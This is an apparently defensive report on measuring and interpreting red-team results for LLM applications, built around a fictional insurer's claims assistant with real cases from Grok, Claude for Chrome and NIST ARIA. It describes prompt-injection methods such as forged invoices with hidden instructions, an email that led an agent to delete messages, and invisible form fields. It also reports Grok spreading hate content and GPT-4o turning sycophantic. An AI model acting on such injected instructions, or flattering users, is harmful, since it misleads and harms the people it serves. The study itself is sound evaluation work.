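
Mohiuddin also suggests reporting how often critical failures occur, for example one in 5,000 runs. A team that saw one failure in 5,000 runs could not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a true rate of almost one in 1,000.

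### Common failures and rare ones

A clean result is good evidence that a failure is not common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely such a result is at two failure rates. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used collection of harmful requests, the chance of a clean result is 7.4 per cent if the true rate is 0.5 per cent, and 0.5 per cent if the true rate is 1 per cent. The result is nearly 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate over the higher one. When the two rates are 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate and barely helps to distinguish them.

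Kaur argues that a clean result can provide more evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 in the first of these comparisons. At a rate of 1 per cent, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a test with only one also favours the lower rate. The comparison does not apply to a claim that something can never happen, because one reproducible failure refutes that claim.

Some failures are too rare for this kind of test. If one prompt in 100,000 causes a failure, even a test with 100,000 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing. For rare failures, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of asking for ever larger tests. For example, the insurer can read the code that enforces the £200 refund limit.

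These calculations also treat every run as independent. Suppose a program generates 3,000 forged invoices, 25 variations on each of 120 templates. If the assistant resists one variation, it will probably resist the others from the same template, so the test provides less information than 3,000 unrelated invoices would. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 invoices then provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the highest rate the test can't rule out rises from 0.1 to about 0.34 per cent. Kaur notes that this is an approximation, but whenever the prompts resemble one another, the true rate could be higher than a calculation from the simple count would indicate.

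### Attackers choose their inputs and try again

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test, but attackers choose their own inputs. If only one phrase in 10,000 gets an undue refund, a test with 3,000 random phrases will probably miss it, but a garage that finds the phrase can put it in every invoice.

Attackers can also retry. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, 100 independent tries have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Real retries are rarely independent. In NIST's tests of hijacked agents, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate only from 57 to 80 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

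Counting trials is a different problem with human red-teamers, because each message depends on the reply to the one before. Kaur treats a tester's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages. If six testers work separately and all fail, that makes six trials, and by the exact formula up to 39 per cent of such campaigns could still succeed. If the testers share notes, there are effectively fewer than six trials.

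A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at finding faults that exist. To measure this, Kaur recommends a positive control, meaning a system known to have the fault. The insurer could prepare two copies of the assistant, plant a flaw in the refund check of one, and not tell the testers which copy has it. If five of the six testers get an undue refund from the flawed copy and none get one from the other, that is some evidence that the other copy has no similar flaw. If nobody finds the planted flaw, the clean result is weak evidence. The planted flaw should be about as hard to find as a real one, which is difficult to judge.

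Kaur gives an invented example of how much this can matter, in which testers report a serious fault in 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test designed to distinguish a 0.1 per cent failure rate from a 0.05 per cent one.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A prompt that has never produced a harmful reply may still have a small chance of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to predict failures that a test was too small to produce. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

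The researchers first estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful reply. If they can see the probability that the model assigns to each word, they can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence even if the model never writes it. Otherwise, they send the same prompt 100 or more times and count the harmful replies. They then use the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful reply.

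The prediction relies on a pattern in the highest probabilities. When they are written as powers of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the best of every ten forged invoices works 1 per cent of the time (10^−2) and the best of every 100 works 3.2 per cent of the time (10^−1.5). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the best of every 1,000 invoices will work about 7.5 per cent of the time (10^−1.125), and the best of every 10,000 about 14 per cent.

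The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all the combinations of model and test size they tried, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

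The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The researchers checked it only for sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set. A real garage might write invoices quite different from those the insurer's program writes, and would probably change them after a refusal.

The insurer may also be unable to see a hosted model's word probabilities. It would then have to submit each invoice many times, and submitting 1,000 invoices 100 times each would take 100,000 runs. In a smaller experiment with repeated prompts, Jones and colleagues predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time, and they were right in 75 per cent of cases. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword, such as the name of an ingredient. A cruder or stricter check would have produced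 different probabilities.

### When the grader misses failures

When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In red-teaming, that thoroughness depends on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Almost every tester in the Singapore pilot used a language model as the grader.

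If a grader catches 80 per cent of failures, it will flag 0.8p of runs, where p is the true failure rate. When it flags none of n runs, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/n on the flagged share, so the limit on p is 3/(0.8n). After 3,000 runs with no flagged failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.125 per cent, or 125 failures in 100,000 conversations.

This correction works only if the grader misses failures at random. A grader that cannot decode encoded text will miss every leak in that form, however many runs there are. The insurer can test for this by giving the grader known failures of each kind, mixed with harmless replies. It does not need a language model to grade refunds, because the dummy payments system's log shows whether money would have moved.

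Graders also raise false alarms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the two errors combine:

reported rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two versions of the assistant both fail 2 per cent of the time, and the grader catches 90 per cent of the failures in each. It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the first version's harmless replies and 5 per cent of the second's, perhaps because the second refuses in an unusual way. The reported failure rates would be 2.8 and 6.7 per cent, so the second version would look more than twice as dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two automated graders often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

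### Which attack success rates can be compared?

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing attack success rates is meaningful only if the rates measure comparable things and measure them accurately. Published research sometimes compares rates that measure different things. In one study they examined, a new attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an older one 31 per cent. But the researchers counted the new attack as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while they judged the older attack on a single response. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 392 will be.

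Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without any attack technique. They repeated each request 50 times with a setting that made the replies more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack techniques had scored 88 per cent with about as many tries, although with a different grader. Most of that technique's apparent success could therefore have come from repetition.

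Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. An insurer would make the same mistake if it counted a correct explanation of how to claim a refund as a successful attack.

The insurer could easily misjudge testing firms if it compares their results without checking how many attempts each allowed. If one firm allows a single attempt at each goal and reports a success rate of 6 per cent, another that allows ten independent attempts would report 46 per cent for the same assistant. For a fair comparison, the firms would also need to use the same goals, configuration, level of access and definition of success. The same applies when the insurer compares results before and after a repair.

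A red team that only looks for faults to repair does not need to know how often its attacks succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming can also provide examples of what a system can do wrong, without measuring how often it does so.

### What the report can say

Many published safety reports leave out the numbers that readers need to interpret a clean result. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one result with an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. That result is from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Even this result is hard to interpret, because Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In one of the four cases, the problem appeared in only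 about half the responses.

The insurer's testers should state what they counted and limit each claim to what they did. The table gives examples.

| What the testers did | What they can claim | What they should state with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained an undue refund and repeated it | The assistant can pay an undue refund | The configuration, the access the attack needed, and the number of tries |
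| Submitted 3,000 independently written forged invoices without success | Invoices of this kind succeed less than 0.1% of the time, at 95% confidence | How they wrote the invoices, the configuration, and how many successes the grader would miss |
| Ran six separate campaigns without success | Six testers with this access could not obtain an undue refund in the time they had | Hours, access, configuration, techniques, and results on a copy with a planted flaw |
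| Read the refund tool's code and checked every route to it | The tool rejects refunds above £200, whatever the model writes | The version of the code and the routes they checked |
| Repeated the same attacks after a repair | The repair reduced the success rate of these attacks | Both rates, both configurations, the tries allowed, and whether the testers adapted the attacks to the repair |

If testers find nothing after a repair but did not adapt their attacks, the result is weak evidence that the repair works, because the repair may block only the wording they used before.

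A badly worded conclusion might read:

> Expert red-teamers attacked the claims assistant for three weeks and could not obtain an undue refund. The assistant is secure against prompt injection.

The first sentence omits what the testers knew, which version they attacked and what they tried. The second covers every possible injection, including those that leak data without involving a refund, so no number of failed attacks could justify it.

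A well-worded conclusion is longer:

> Six testers spent 600 hours trying to obtain undue refunds from release candidate 4 of the claims assistant. They had only customer accounts for the first four days, then received the system prompt, code, data map and filter settings. They worked in staging with the real refund code, 2,000 invented claims and account blocking turned off. None of them obtained an undue refund, although five did in a copy with a flaw planted in the refund check. A program also submitted 3,000 independently written forged invoices in English, once each. The payments log showed no undue refunds, so the success rate for invoices of this kind is below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This limit does not apply to attackers who adapt their invoices after a refusal. The testers did not try hidden instructions in photographs, or attacks in Welsh, Polish or Punjabi.

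A manager who reads the second version can see that anyone with a camera could try something the testers did not, and can decide whether to pay for another week of testing or launch without photo uploads.

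## How long does a pre-launch result hold after release?

A pre-launch result holds until something changes that could affect it, whether that is the application, its users or what attackers know. Some results can hold through many changes. If the refund tool's code rejects anything above £200, it will do so whichever model the insurer uses, until somebody edits the code. But a finding that 3 of 400 forged invoices worked could be out of date the day after launch if the provider updates the model.

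### When to test again

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends periodic red-teaming after release and names events that call for it, including new threats, edits to the system prompt, new or modified security measures, further training of the model, and drift. Drift happens when real-world conditions move away from those of the test. After a storm, for example, the claims assistant might get hundreds of questions about fallen trees, which the testers barely covered. The right answer to a familiar question can also change, such as when the insurer shortens its deadline for reporting damage. An application that learns from its users' messages can change without anybody editing it.

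The institute describes two ways to retest. A team can work through the system part by part and then evaluate the whole, as in a security audit, or it can concentrate on one scenario, threat or attack method. The narrower approach costs less and suits most single changes, provided the team can tell which earlier results the change might affect. For the claims assistant, the choices might look like this:

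| Change | What to repeat | What can stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every attack, and ordinary questions about cover | Reviews of unchanged code, such as the £200 limit and the identity check |
| Edited system prompt | The stored attacks, some long conversations, and new attacks aimed at the edited rule | The same code reviews, and tests of each filter on its own |
| New tool or data source | Permission tests, every attack path through the addition, and a sample of the old attacks | Code reviews of the other tools, and tests of each filter on its own |
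| Changed filter | Attacks that the old filter blocked or nearly blocked, and harmless messages that the new one might block | Attacks that testers ran with that filter switched off |
| New users | Permission tests with their accounts, attacks in their languages, and questions they are likely to ask | Attacks from the existing types of user |
| Newly published attack | The new technique, adapted to the assistant, for each serious harm | Code reviews, and old results as evidence about older attacks only |

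Adding a tool calls for rerunning a sample of the old attacks, because the tool's description becomes part of the model's input and can affect even conversations that never use the tool.

New data sources can also add more attack paths than developers expect. The insurer's original map had three places to write, four private sources and three exits, which made 36 candidate paths. Suppose the insurer connects the assistant to a garage booking system that holds customers' home addresses. This fifth private source raises the total to 45. If garages can also type notes into the system, it becomes a fourth place to write and the total rises to 60.

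The provider could change the model without the insurer noticing. Providers often offer a fixed version of a model alongside a name that always points to the newest one, and the insurer should use the fixed version. Even then, the provider may adjust its own filters, and it will eventually retire the version. The insurer could send the same 100 harmless prompts every night and compare the share of refusals and tool calls with previous weeks. If either share shifted suddenly, the insurer would have reason to ask the provider what had changed and to run the stored attacks without waiting for an answer.

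Several small changes may each pass a narrow retest but work badly together, such as ten edits to the system prompt. This may have happened with the training changes behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model too flattering. The insurer therefore needs an occasional full red-team exercise, perhaps once a year, even if it has retested after every change.

### Grok's system prompt in May and July 2025

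xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users who tag it in posts on the social network X. In 2025, changes to its instructions repeatedly caused failures in the live product.

According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change had circumvented its code review. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers.

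In February, users had spotted an earlier change of this kind, an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer told them an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation.

The July failure had a different cause. According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of the bot added old instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The underlying model had not changed. One instruction was not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, and others were to match the tone of the post and keep the reply engaging. xAI said, in a passage Willison also quotes, that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. xAI switched the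 bot off at about 3.13 p.m. the next day, 16 hours after the update.

xAI said it normally tests each new model on its own, then connects it to Grok and red-teams the combination, including the system prompt. However good those tests were, they could not have revealed the effect of instructions that entered the prompt afterwards. A retest could have revealed it, but only with the right conversations. An instruction to match the tone of a post does little harm in a thread about football. After removing the instructions, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had set off the failure.

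The review that xAI promised in May would not necessarily have prevented the July failure, because the text arrived through other code. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear in the company's published prompt history. The insurer should therefore check both the file where its developers write the prompt and the final text its code sends to the model. A program can compare the fixed part of that text with the tested version and block the release if a single character differs.

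In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), legislators asked what testing xAI completes before it deploys updates and whether the May change followed a different process. The insurer should ask its own suppliers both questions.

### Claude for Chrome's limited release

A company that expects its test results to be incomplete can release the product to a few people first. In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms.

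Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports tests on 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios. New safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6 per cent to 11.2 per cent. They stopped one previously successful attack, in which an attacker claimed by email that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as invisible form fields, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

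Willison called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate". That is fair for an unsupervised agent with access to someone's email, which is what Anthropic tested. The pilot had more protection. By default, Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial websites. The company also looked for users whose work was not sensitive. It thus limited how much damage an attack could do as well as how many people it could reach.

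Anthropic said internal testing could not reproduce the full complexity of real browsing. Its staff could not predict everything users would ask for, which sites they would visit or what form malicious content would take there, and attackers were constantly developing new methods.

The Claude in Chrome extension is now available on every paid plan, and Claude can act without the user approving each step. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two added safeguards: probes that scan web content for injections, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. Anthropic retired the test from the time of the pilot because no attack in it succeeded against three of the newest models, even without these safeguards. It built a harder test from attacks by professional red-teamers.

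| Model | Safeguards | Successful attacks in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None added | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The best available in November 2025, including probes | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None added | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0.3% |

A pre-launch result can become out of date even if the application doesn't change. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 had a perfect score on the old test but failed 3.8 per cent of the time on the new one. The safeguards from November 2025 made little difference to Opus 4.5 once the attacks improved.

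These figures are not comparable with the 11.2 per cent from the pilot, because the attacks are different and the rates without added safeguards count only attacks that reached the model. Anthropic also had to replace its grader, because the model it had used in November was no longer available. An insurer that stores the full transcripts of its tests can at least rescore the old replies with a new grader. On a help page, Anthropic gives another figure, below 0.08 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, from an internal test that combined known techniques.

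It is hard to tell how much the limited release contributed to the improvement. Anthropic trains its models on successful attacks found by its own automated attackers, by outside red-teamers and by monitoring real use. It does not give a separate count for each source, so it is unclear how many of the attacks only real use could have revealed.

### NIST's comparison of three kinds of test

NIST's ARIA programme has compared ordinary use with other kinds of test more directly. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

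NIST tested the applications in three ways. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they normally might, for example to plan a meal. Expert annotators then rated the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers answered questionnaires. The table shows example scores from NIST (2025), on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

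| Kind of test | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each kind of test gave the highest risk score for a different application. Red-teaming the meal planner produced a risk score only a little over half the score from eight fixed prompts. For the television guide, ordinary use scored as riskier than deliberate attack.

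The evidence is preliminary. NIST warns against comparing scores between applications because the tasks differ, and *Branching Out* (2025) says the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. Some of the gaps could be due to chance, especially because there were so few fixed prompts. The pilot is stronger evidence that the three kinds of test can disagree than that any one of them is best.

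People who used the applications also disagreed with the expert annotators. In field testing, users' answers gave the trip planner a risk score of 1.67, while the annotators' score was 3.06. The meal planner had a similar gap, but users of the television guide saw more risk than the annotators did. If the insurer judged a limited release by customer satisfaction alone, it could easily miss a confident, friendly reply describing cover that doesn't exist.

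Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about. NIST says field testing with enough people can also show how often an application helps or harms its users, and which users. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations.

### A limited release for the claims assistant

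The insurer could open the assistant to 500 customers for four weeks, with claims handlers approving every refund. The handlers would see how customers describe their accidents, which photographs they upload and where they give up.

Four weeks also gives habits time to form. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends observing people over several sessions, partly because they adapt to the technology. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues for testing second-order effects, such as changes in users' behaviour. A handler who has approved 200 correct refunds may approve the next one without reading it, and no test of the assistant's replies would reveal that.

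As in other user trials, few customers in a limited release will try to attack the application, so the testers should keep attacking it throughout the release from fictitious customer accounts.

The restrictions that make a limited release safe also make it less like the final product. If a handler approves every refund, four weeks without incident provide no evidence about what happens when the assistant pays without approval. When the insurer removes that approval step, it should treat this as a configuration change and repeat the refund attacks. Opening the assistant to more customers changes who uses it, so the insurer could expand access from 500 customers to 5,000 and then to everyone, deciding beforehand which findings would stop the next expansion.

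### Regression tests and bug bounties

A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. For the claims assistant, a program could run 200 stored attacks and 200 ordinary questions after every change and compare the results with the last approved version's. This is the easiest way to protect against a failure like Grok's in July, provided the program sends its messages through the complete application, including some in the middle of hostile conversations. The ordinary questions would catch an edit that made the assistant refuse too much.

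Regression tests can find only known problems that have returned and new problems that resemble them. They also become outdated, as Anthropic's browser test did. The insurer should add to the test set each attack that succeeds in testing or in live use, and keep some attacks hidden from the developers who tune the filters. Otherwise the filters may end up blocking the attacks in the test set but few others.

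A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. It brings in people with different ideas and has no fixed end date, so someone who reads about a new technique in March can try it on the assistant that week. Anthropic reports that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. That is a company's summary of its own experience, but it supports using people alongside the stored tests.

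A bounty is a poor measure of safety, however. If nobody reports a flaw for six months, the assistant may be secure, the reward may be too small, or the best researchers may be busy elsewhere. A bounty also doesn't usually attract reports of harm that involves no attacker, such as a customer misunderstanding what her policy covers. The insurer would have to give researchers test accounts and invented claims, as it does its own testers. It should also start the bounty with the limited release, while handlers still approve refunds.

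### Does monitoring come too late?

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should expect security failures when running LLM applications. Testing and better models cannot remove every fault, so developers need to monitor the whole system after release. They base this approach on endpoint detection and response, in which security teams continuously watch an organisation's computers for signs of an attack and act on what they find.

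Attacks on language models are harder to spot than ordinary software faults, because a manipulated reply can look normal. Zhang and colleagues therefore match each kind of attack to records that might reveal it. For a forged invoice, the insurer could look for invisible characters or instructions in a field that should contain only a price. It could also log which documents the system retrieves. If one garage's invoice keeps appearing in unrelated customers' conversations, somebody may have written it to match as many questions as possible. The same logs can reveal drift when the document store or the settings change. Their position paper argues for these signals but does not establish how many real attacks they would catch.

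Monitoring finds harm only after it has begun, and without a rule for switching the product off, the harm can keep growing while staff watch. xAI had promised a round-the-clock monitoring team for Grok in May, yet the bot's July instructions stayed live for 16 hours. The company noticed the bad replies in the morning but left the bot running until the afternoon.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the insurer can undo the harm. If Priya's injury details reach Daniel, no alert can get them back, so the insurer has to rely on permission checks and test them before launch. But the insurer could hold each refund for 24 hours, which would give staff time to cancel an undue one after an alert.

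Some warning signs also appear before any harm. The garage's invoice already contains hidden text when the insurer receives it, perhaps days before a customer's question causes the application to retrieve it. A monitor that checks uploads, or reviews each tool call before it runs, can stop the attack. Such a monitor is another safeguard, so the red team should attack it like the others.

False alarms limit what monitoring can do. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations a month, ten of which contain an attack. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would raise about 1,009 alerts, of which nine would be real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take staff 84 hours a month. Reviewers may also be unable to settle some cases. In the ARIA pilot, annotators deciding whether an application had broken a rule answered "unable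 to determine" in 111 of 741 ratings.

Alerts based on facts in the database avoid much of this work. A program can check whether each refund matches a duplicate payment and whether every record the assistant opened belonged to the logged-in customer, without anyone having to interpret a conversation. Staff also have fewer conversations to read, which matters because the logs may contain medical details.
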